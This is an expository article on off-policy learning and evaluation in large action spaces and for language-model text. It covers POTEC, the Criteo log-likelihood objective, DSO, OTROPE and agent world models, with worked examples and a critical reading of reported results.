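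$$\nabla_\theta V(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[q(x,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|x)\big].$$

Changing the parameters in the direction of the vector $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|x)$ makes action $a$ more likely, and the gradient adds up these vectors in proportion to the rewards. The old policy $\pi_0$ chose the logged actions, so estimating the gradient from the log requires importance weights. The IPS gradient multiplies each record's vector by its reward and by the weight $\pi_\theta(a|x)/\pi_0(a|x)$ of the logged action, then averages over the log.

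With thousands of actions, these weights add noise, as they do in evaluation, but here the noise enters at every training step. A doubly robust version exists, but reward noise limits it in the same way.

### POTEC step by step

Saito, Yao and Joachims (2025), in *POTEC*, use the gradient to choose a cluster and a reward model to choose an action within it. They split the policy into two stages:

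$$\pi(a|x) = \sum_c \pi^{1\mathrm{st}}_\theta(c|x)\,\pi^{2\mathrm{nd}}(a|x,c).$$

Training takes four steps.

1. Fit $\hat h$ to reward differences between pairs of actions in the same cluster, as for OffCEM.
2. Fit a baseline $\hat g$ for each cluster, and set $\hat f = \hat g + \hat h$.
3. Fix the second stage: in any cluster, it picks the action with the highest $\hat h$.
4. Train the first stage by gradient ascent, with the second stage held fixed.

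The gradient estimate in the last step has the same structure as OffCEM. Let $s_\theta(x,c) = \nabla_\theta\log\pi^{1\mathrm{st}}_\theta(c|x)$, and let $\hat f^*(x,c)$ be the predicted reward of the action that the second stage would pick in cluster $c$. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\hat V_{\mathrm{POTEC}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big\{ w(x_i,c_{a_i})\big(r_i-\hat f(x_i,a_i)\big)s_\theta(x_i,c_{a_i}) + \sum_c \pi^{1\mathrm{st}}_\theta(c|x_i)\,\hat f^*(x_i,c)\,s_\theta(x_i,c)\Big\},$$

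where $w(x,c) = \pi^{1\mathrm{st}}_\theta(c|x)/\pi_0(c|x)$. The estimate is unbiased if the logging policy gives every cluster some probability in every context and the model is locally correct. Local correctness also makes the second stage optimal, since a model with the right differences ranks the actions in each cluster correctly.

The best cluster depends on which action the second stage would choose within each one. Suppose the jazz cluster has two playlists with expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, the pop cluster has two with expected rewards of 0.6 each, and the old policy showed all four equally often. Training on the MIPS estimate would favour pop, because the logged rewards average 0.6 for pop and 0.5 for jazz. Now suppose POTEC's model predicts 0.8 and 0 for the jazz playlists, which is 0.1 too low for both. The second stage would pick the better playlist. The value for jazz in the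 gradient would then be the prediction of 0.8 plus the average error of 0.1, or 0.9, so training would move towards jazz.

The number of clusters determines how much of the choice each stage makes. With a single cluster, the second stage picks the best-predicted action in the whole catalogue, which is pure regression. Local correctness then requires the model to predict the difference between every two actions correctly. With one cluster per action, the first stage makes the whole choice and the cluster weights become ordinary importance weights. Local correctness holds automatically, because no two actions share a cluster. The gradient then equals the doubly robust gradient, or the IPS gradient if the model predicts zero everywhere. Saito and colleagues expect an intermediate number to work best, but they give no rule for choosing it.

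In *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (2026), Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues, including Saito, write that existing learning methods can't learn to choose items added after the log ended, because the log has no feedback on them. They propose learning from features that the log contains in other combinations.

### POTEC's tests

POTEC was released as a preprint in February 2024 and appeared as a spotlight paper at the ICLR conference in 2025. The preprint reports simulations with 4,000 records, 2,000 actions and 30 clusters by default. POTEC learned better policies than regression, the IPS gradient and the doubly robust gradient. It was the only method whose results improved with more data, and its results held steady as the number of actions grew, provided the number of clusters stayed the same. Its lead was largest when there were few true clusters, but it was still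 competitive when there were 200.

In the simulation, POTEC used the true clusters, which no firm would have. But the rival methods also had an advantage, because Saito and colleagues tuned their settings on the true test results and left POTEC's fixed. To see how much the clusters mattered, they moved some of the actions to the wrong clusters. POTEC still outperformed all the baselines with 30% of the assignments wrong, and with about half wrong it did roughly as well as the two gradient methods.

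They also added errors directly to the reward model. Errors in the reward level of a whole cluster hardly affected POTEC but badly hurt pure regression, as the theory predicts. Errors about individual actions hurt both methods, though POTEC less.

For data with real structure, Saito and colleagues returned to EUR-Lex 4K and Wiki10-31K. POTEC beat the baselines on both with anywhere from 2 to 100 clusters, even when the clusters were learned from the log alone. Clusters made with the full set of correct labels did only slightly better. These collections had too few pairs for the pairwise step, so Saito and colleagues used ordinary regression instead, although Saito, Ren and Joachims had reported using the two-step procedure on the same collections for OffCEM. The results therefore support the two-stage policy more than pairwise regression, since the evidence that pairwise regression helps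 POTEC comes from simulated data. The rewards were also nearly free of noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05 around means close to 0 or 1.

### The objection from Criteo

POTEC follows a common strategy in this field, which is to find a more accurate estimator and then train a policy to maximize its estimate. Aouali and Otmane Sakhi, of the advertising company Criteo, dispute this strategy. In *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, published at the ICML conference in 2026, they argue that the main obstacle with very large catalogues is the optimization itself.

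The usual policy gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Under IPS, a recorded click pushes the policy towards the clicked item in proportion to the probability the policy already gives that item, so the push is tiny if a million items start out equally likely. Aouali and Sakhi construct a case in which one action is worth 1, the rest are worth 0, and training starts from equal probabilities. With a million actions and step sizes of at most 1, their bound implies that the policy's value is still at least 0.9 below the best possible value after about 20,000 steps. They also prove that the number of local maxima, where training can get stuck, may grow exponentially with the number of actions. Both results are worst cases, so they don't show how often these problems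 occur.

Their alternative puts a logarithm in the objective:

$$\hat U(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{r_i}{\max\{\pi_0(a_i|x_i),\,\tau\}}\,\log\pi(a_i|x_i).$$

Without the logarithm, this formula is IPS with a floor $\tau$ under the logging probabilities. The logarithm makes training imitate the logged actions, with more weight on those that earned rewards and those the logging policy seldom took. The update toward an action no longer shrinks as the current policy's probability of choosing it falls. If the scores are linear in the parameters, the objective is also concave, so any local maximum is a global maximum. Aouali and Sakhi do not present the formula as new, since similar ones are common in reinforcement learning.

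They compared the methods on data from MovieLens (60,000 items), Twitch (200,000) and GoodReads (a million). Each context was half of a user's history, and an item earned a reward if it was in the other half. Across batch sizes and learning-rate schedules, weighted log-likelihood training was stable and learned better policies than POTEC on all three datasets. When they varied the number of clusters, POTEC matched it on MovieLens with 1,000 clusters but never matched it on Twitch.

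These tests fell well outside the conditions that POTEC's theory assumes. The logging policy showed each user only items from a personal list of 100, so at most 100 of the 2,000 clusters in the main test could appear for any given user. For the other clusters, POTEC relied entirely on its reward model, a linear regression without the pairwise step. Real recommenders may well work this way, and the log-likelihood method still performed better when Aouali and Sakhi changed the length of the list. But nobody has compared the two methods on the kind of problem POTEC was built for, with a few thousand actions and every cluster in the log. Aouali and Sakhi also tested smaller catalogues, of 100 to 5,000 films, but there they compared the log-likelihood method only against IPS with a floor.

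They also report that a lower estimation error did not predict a better policy. One variant of IPS, which softens the weights by raising the logging probabilities to a power below one, had a larger error than MIPS on every dataset but learned better policies. This is limited evidence, because MIPS can't distinguish the actions within a cluster and would learn a poor policy even with perfect optimization. OffCEM and POTEC make a cleaner comparison, because Aouali and Sakhi prove that with unlimited data the same policy maximizes both. That policy picks the action with the highest sum of predicted reward and average model error in its cluster. Yet POTEC consistently learned better policies than direct maximization of OffCEM. They attribute this to POTEC searching over 2,000 clusters instead of up to a million actions. By their account, POTEC improves optimization, although its inventors presented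 it mainly as a way to reduce bias and variance.

The objection applies only to training. The log-likelihood objective is useless for estimating a policy's value, and its errors are too large to fit on the same chart as the other methods'. Aouali and Sakhi state that it cannot be used for off-policy evaluation, or for choosing among finished policies when the choice depends on accurate values. A firm that trained its recommender with this objective would still need an estimator such as OffCEM, or a live test, to find out whether the new policy was better than the old one.

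## Logged feedback on text written by language models

Saito and Joachims listed language models among the applications of off-policy evaluation in the abstract of their 2022 paper, although they ran no experiments on text. The framework fits text fairly easily, with the user's request as the context, the text the model writes as the action, and a click or rating as the reward, but the number of possible texts makes evaluation difficult.

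### Why text is the extreme case

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the importance weight of a logged response is a product too:

$$w(x,a)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\,|\,x,a_{<t})}{\pi_0(a_t\,|\,x,a_{<t})}.$$

If the new model gives each of 200 tokens 1.05 times the old probability, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. At 0.95 times, the weight is about 0.00004.

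Responses as one-sided as these are rare, and the variance depends on the average squared weight. Suppose that at every token, half the old model's probability lies on tokens the new model makes 5% more likely and half on tokens it makes 5% less likely. The average squared weight over 200 tokens is then 1.65. With differences of 20%, it is about 2,550, the same as for a policy that always picks one particular item, evaluated on data logged by choosing uniformly among 2,550 items. At 400 tokens, it is 6.5 million.

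In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried whole-response weights on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Stabilizing the weights raised the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative) from under 1% of the log to over 80%. The weighted estimates still identified the better of two systems only 47% of the time, close to chance. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to the log containing too few responses of the kind the new systems typically write, which stabilizing the weights does not change. The token probabilities were also unreliable. For a copy of the logging system, every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size 100%, but before stabilization it was 26%.

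They did much better by having each system write new responses and scoring those with an automatic judge calibrated on a small set of expensive ratings. This method ranked 94% of pairs correctly. A firm can generate a new model's text without showing it to anyone, so it lacks only the users' reaction.

### The sentence as an embedding

Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), including Saito and Joachims, avoid token-level weights in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* by having the policy choose a prompt instead of the text. The final version of the paper appeared at the RecSys conference as *An Off-Policy Learning Approach for Steering Sentence Generation towards Personalization* (2025). The example in the conference slides is the film *WALL-E*. The policy picks a keyword for each user, such as "sci-fi" or "romance". A language model with fixed parameters then writes a sentence about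 the film from the title and the keyword, and the user clicks or doesn't.

With 1,000 keywords there are 1,000 actions, and IPS or POTEC could treat them like any others. But two keywords may lead to nearly the same sentence, in which case a click on one sentence is evidence about both keywords. The method, Direct Sentence Off-policy gradient (DSO), uses this by giving the sentence the role that the embedding has in MIPS. No direct effect holds by the set-up, because the user sees the sentence and never the prompt. (A prompt that also slowed the page down would break it.)

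A whole sentence is too detailed an embedding, since a language model seldom writes the same one twice. DSO therefore pools similar sentences with a kernel $K(s,s')$, a function that is large when two sentences are alike. Similarity here means a short distance between the vectors that represent the sentences inside a language model. A Gaussian kernel gives sentences less influence the further apart they are, while a uniform kernel counts all sentences within a fixed distance equally and ignores the rest. Writing $\phi(s)$ for the neighbourhood of sentence $s$, the weight is

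$$w(\phi(s),x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(\phi(s)|x)}{\pi_0(\phi(s)|x)},\qquad \pi(\phi(s)|x)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|x),\;s'\sim p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(\cdot|x,a)}\big[K(s,s')\big].$$

This is a marginal importance weight with neighbourhoods of sentences as the embedding. Each logged reward enters the policy gradient multiplied by the weight and by $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\phi(s)|x)$. Kiyohara and colleagues show that the product of those two factors equals

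$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x),\;s'\sim p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(\cdot|x,a)}\left[\frac{K(s,s')\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|x)}{\pi_0(\phi(s)|x)}\right].$$

For each record, the algorithm draws a prompt from the current policy, has the language model write a sentence, and compares that sentence with the logged one. The more similar the two sentences are, the more the logged reward counts towards making that prompt more likely. One click can therefore affect many prompts, including some that the old policy never used. The formula's denominator does not depend on the policy in training, so the algorithm needs to estimate it only once.

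### Kernel width

Suppose three prompts, "space", "robots" and "romance", each lead to one fixed sentence. The logging policy picks the prompts with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the target policy with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Users click on the sentences 20%, 30% and 10% of the time, so the target policy's true click rate is 0.27. The table shows how the weights and the average estimate of that rate change as a uniform kernel gets wider.

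| | No pooling | "Space" and "robots" pooled | All pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of "space" | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Weight of "robots" | 8 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Weight of "romance" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Average estimate | 0.27 | 0.205 | 0.17 |

Without pooling, the estimate is right on average but relies on a weight of 8. Pooling lowers the largest weight, but it lets the less popular "space" sentence stand in for the "robots" one. The assumption of no direct effect, which holds for the exact sentence, fails for the neighbourhood. The leading term in the bias formula for DSO reflects this failure, and two smaller terms come from taking the gradient over neighbourhoods. All three shrink as the kernel narrows, while the variance grows.

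A reward model could in principle correct part of the bias, as one does in OffCEM. But Kiyohara and colleagues found no useful doubly robust version of DSO, because the gradient of the model-based term would itself need importance sampling.

### How DSO performed

In the first test, vectors of five numbers stood in for prompts and sentences. The formula linking them allowed different prompts to produce similar sentences, which is the situation DSO exploits. With 1,000 prompts, DSO learned a better policy from 500 records than regression, IPS, the doubly robust gradient or POTEC did from 8,000.

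DSO was also less sensitive to kernel width when a fitted model estimated the denominator. Kiyohara and colleagues explain that a squared-error fit hardly distinguishes a density of 0.00001 from one of 0.0001. If the model estimates 0.0001 when the true density is 0.00001, the weight is ten times too small. Like capping the weights, this reduces variance and presumably adds bias.

For the second test, they built a benchmark called OfflinePrompts. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight language model, wrote film descriptions from a title and one of 1,000 keywords, and the log had 50,000 records. Over 25 runs, the average gain from DSO was about five times that of the other methods. The gain is the improvement over descriptions written without a keyword, so this doesn't mean DSO got five times as many clicks.

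The rewards for these descriptions came from a simulator, not from users. Kiyohara and colleagues trained the simulator, a small neural network, on film ratings from MovieLens, paired with generic descriptions by the same language model. The network learned which kinds of film each person rates highly. Using it to score descriptions also assumes that people respond to a description the way they rate a film.

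The fivefold figure also seems unlikely to hold elsewhere. In *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026) ran their own DSO-style method on OfflinePrompts with five random seeds. It reached a policy value of 0.268, with a standard error of 0.046, against 0.227 for regression on prompts and 0.103 for the logging policy. Its gain over the logging policy was therefore about a third larger than regression's, with overlapping error ranges, though the experiment was not an exact repetition.

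Both experiments by Kiyohara and colleagues tested policy learning. One could also estimate a policy's value by averaging the rewards with DSO's weights, a form of MIPS, but they did not report how accurate such estimates are. Good learning results would not establish that accuracy, because the Criteo experiments showed that good policies can come from poor value estimates.

### Does changing only the prompt keep a model safe?

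Kiyohara and colleagues give safety as one reason to train a prompt policy. Fine-tuning changes a language model's parameters and may undo its safety training, and they argue that adapting only the prompts avoids this risk. Their experiments did not test this argument, because they measured reward and not harmful output.

It is right that the frozen model's chance of writing something harmful, for any given prompt and context, is the same as before. But the system's rate of harm is an average over prompts, $\sum_a \pi(a|x)\,h(x,a)$, where $h$ is that chance and $\pi$ is the policy that picks the prompt, and training changes $\pi$. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 prompts produce a misleading description 20% of the time and the others 0.1% of the time. A policy that picks prompts at random misleads on about 0.3% of visits. If misleading descriptions attract more clicks, training will favour those ten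 prompts, and the rate can rise to 20% without any change to the model.

So the argument holds only if every candidate prompt is acceptable in every context. With a fixed list of keywords, a firm can partly check this by generating sentences from each prompt and reviewing them before training. Checking is much harder if the policy can compose prompts freely.

### What a click measures

A click shows that a particular user chose to follow a particular sentence at that moment. Averaged over many users, clicks can show which descriptions attract more interest, but not whether a description was accurate or whether the user was glad to have followed it. A missing click is even harder to interpret, since the user may have disliked the film, the wording or neither.

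Suppose 10% of users click on an accurate description of a film and 80% of those finish it, while 12% click on an exaggerated description and 40% of those finish it. Then 8% of all users finish the film with the accurate description, but only 4.8% with the exaggerated one. If the firm records clicks as the reward, even a perfect off-policy estimator would rank the exaggerated description higher, because it estimates only the recorded reward. The simulated reward in OfflinePrompts has the same weakness, since it scores how well a description suits the user's taste without checking whether the description is true of the film.

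A firm can test an easily collected measure against a better one on a small sample. Landesberg and Narayan learned to predict ratings that were harder to obtain from the scores of an automatic judge, then checked for each new system whether the prediction errors averaged zero. Three systems passed, but the fourth, which they had designed to be unhelpful, failed because the predictions overstated its quality by 0.31. The same check would work if clicks were the easily collected measure and finished films the better one. It can't detect harms that the better measure also misses, such as harm to people other than the user.

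### Evaluating language models from logs in 2026

All the estimators so far assume that the logging policy chose actions using only the recorded context. This assumption fails when users pick the model themselves. A user who likes short summaries may choose a model known for them and also rate it higher. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (May 2026) address this by supplementing the logs with data from a small experiment that assigns models at random and from rerunning every model on stored requests. They again assume no direct effect, meaning that the choice of model affects the outcome only through the text the model writes. They also assume that the user's hidden traits don't influence the text once the request and the model are fixed, which rules out long conversations.

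Under these and some technical conditions, they prove that the experiment and the reruns are enough to determine each model's value. The experiment shows how users score a given text, and the reruns show which texts each model writes. The log is useful only for reducing error. In a summarization benchmark with 2,000 logged records and 20 randomized ratings, the best two methods that used the log selected better models than the experiment alone did, but two others selected worse ones. With 200 randomized ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better than any of them. The method averages predicted rewards over the regenerated texts and doesn't use marginal weights. The benchmark's logs were resampled from stored outputs, so the method has not yet been tested on real self-selection.

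Agents raise a different problem. They take many steps in a changing environment, so rerunning them requires the environment as well. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (June 2026) replace importance weights, which spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude in their data, with a simulator learned from the log. The agent acts, the simulator generates what the agent would see next, and a reward model scores the run. This depends on the simulator staying accurate in situations that the new agent reaches but the old one rarely did. The simulator's rankings had an average correlation of 0.82 with the true ones, but five of the six tests ranked one agent against copies of itself that took 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their actions at random. Telling two good agents apart is harder, and a correct ranking doesn't imply that the estimated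 values are correct.

The method closest to MIPS appeared in September, in *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026). It starts from human ratings of an old model's responses and unrated responses from a new one. It predicts ratings for the new responses with automatic judges, then corrects the predictions with the judges' errors on the old responses, as a doubly robust estimator would. The weights on those errors come from optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another with the least total movement, in a space where similar texts lie close together. Without the smoothing added for computation, this amounts to matching each new response to its nearest rated one and weighting each old response by the share of new responses matched to it.

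These weights replace marginal weights and require no probabilities from either model, so they suit models that a firm can reach only through an API. The method still needs overlap, meaning there must be rated responses near everything the new model writes. It also needs the judges' errors to vary smoothly with the text's position in the space. On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, the average error in GPT-4's estimated win rate was 0.049 with this method and 0.088 with a doubly robust estimator. With simple word-count vectors in place of learned ones, the doubly robust estimator did as well or better in two of four comparisons.

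### Tests on real logs

There appears to be no published test of MIPS, OffCEM or DSO on logs from a deployed language model. Schweisthal and colleagues come close by adapting MIPS and OffCEM to text. They learn a small set of codes for types of text, train a policy to choose a code, and sample from the old system until it produces text with that code. On OfflinePrompts, the policy trained on these codes improved on the old one by 0.103 with MIPS-style weights, 0.109 with OffCEM-style weights and 0.133 with plain regression. On a headline-writing task, the differences were within the margin of error. Both experiments used simulated rewards.

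Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, used real logs from a health coach built on a language model. They evaluated only the coach's choice of tool and whether its style was concise or detailed. These choices give eight possible actions, few enough for ordinary importance weights, and the language model that writes the text stays the same. Ozolcer and Bae had to estimate the logging probabilities because the system had not recorded them.

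Always using a tool had the highest estimated total reward, 0.304 against 0.044 for never using one. But it scored lower on both of the components reported separately, and led only after the researchers weighted them by the user's health literacy. It also appeared to harm users with low health literacy and high confidence, whose estimated satisfaction fell by 1.4 standard deviations. The study had seven users in four such groups, so at least one group had no more than one person.
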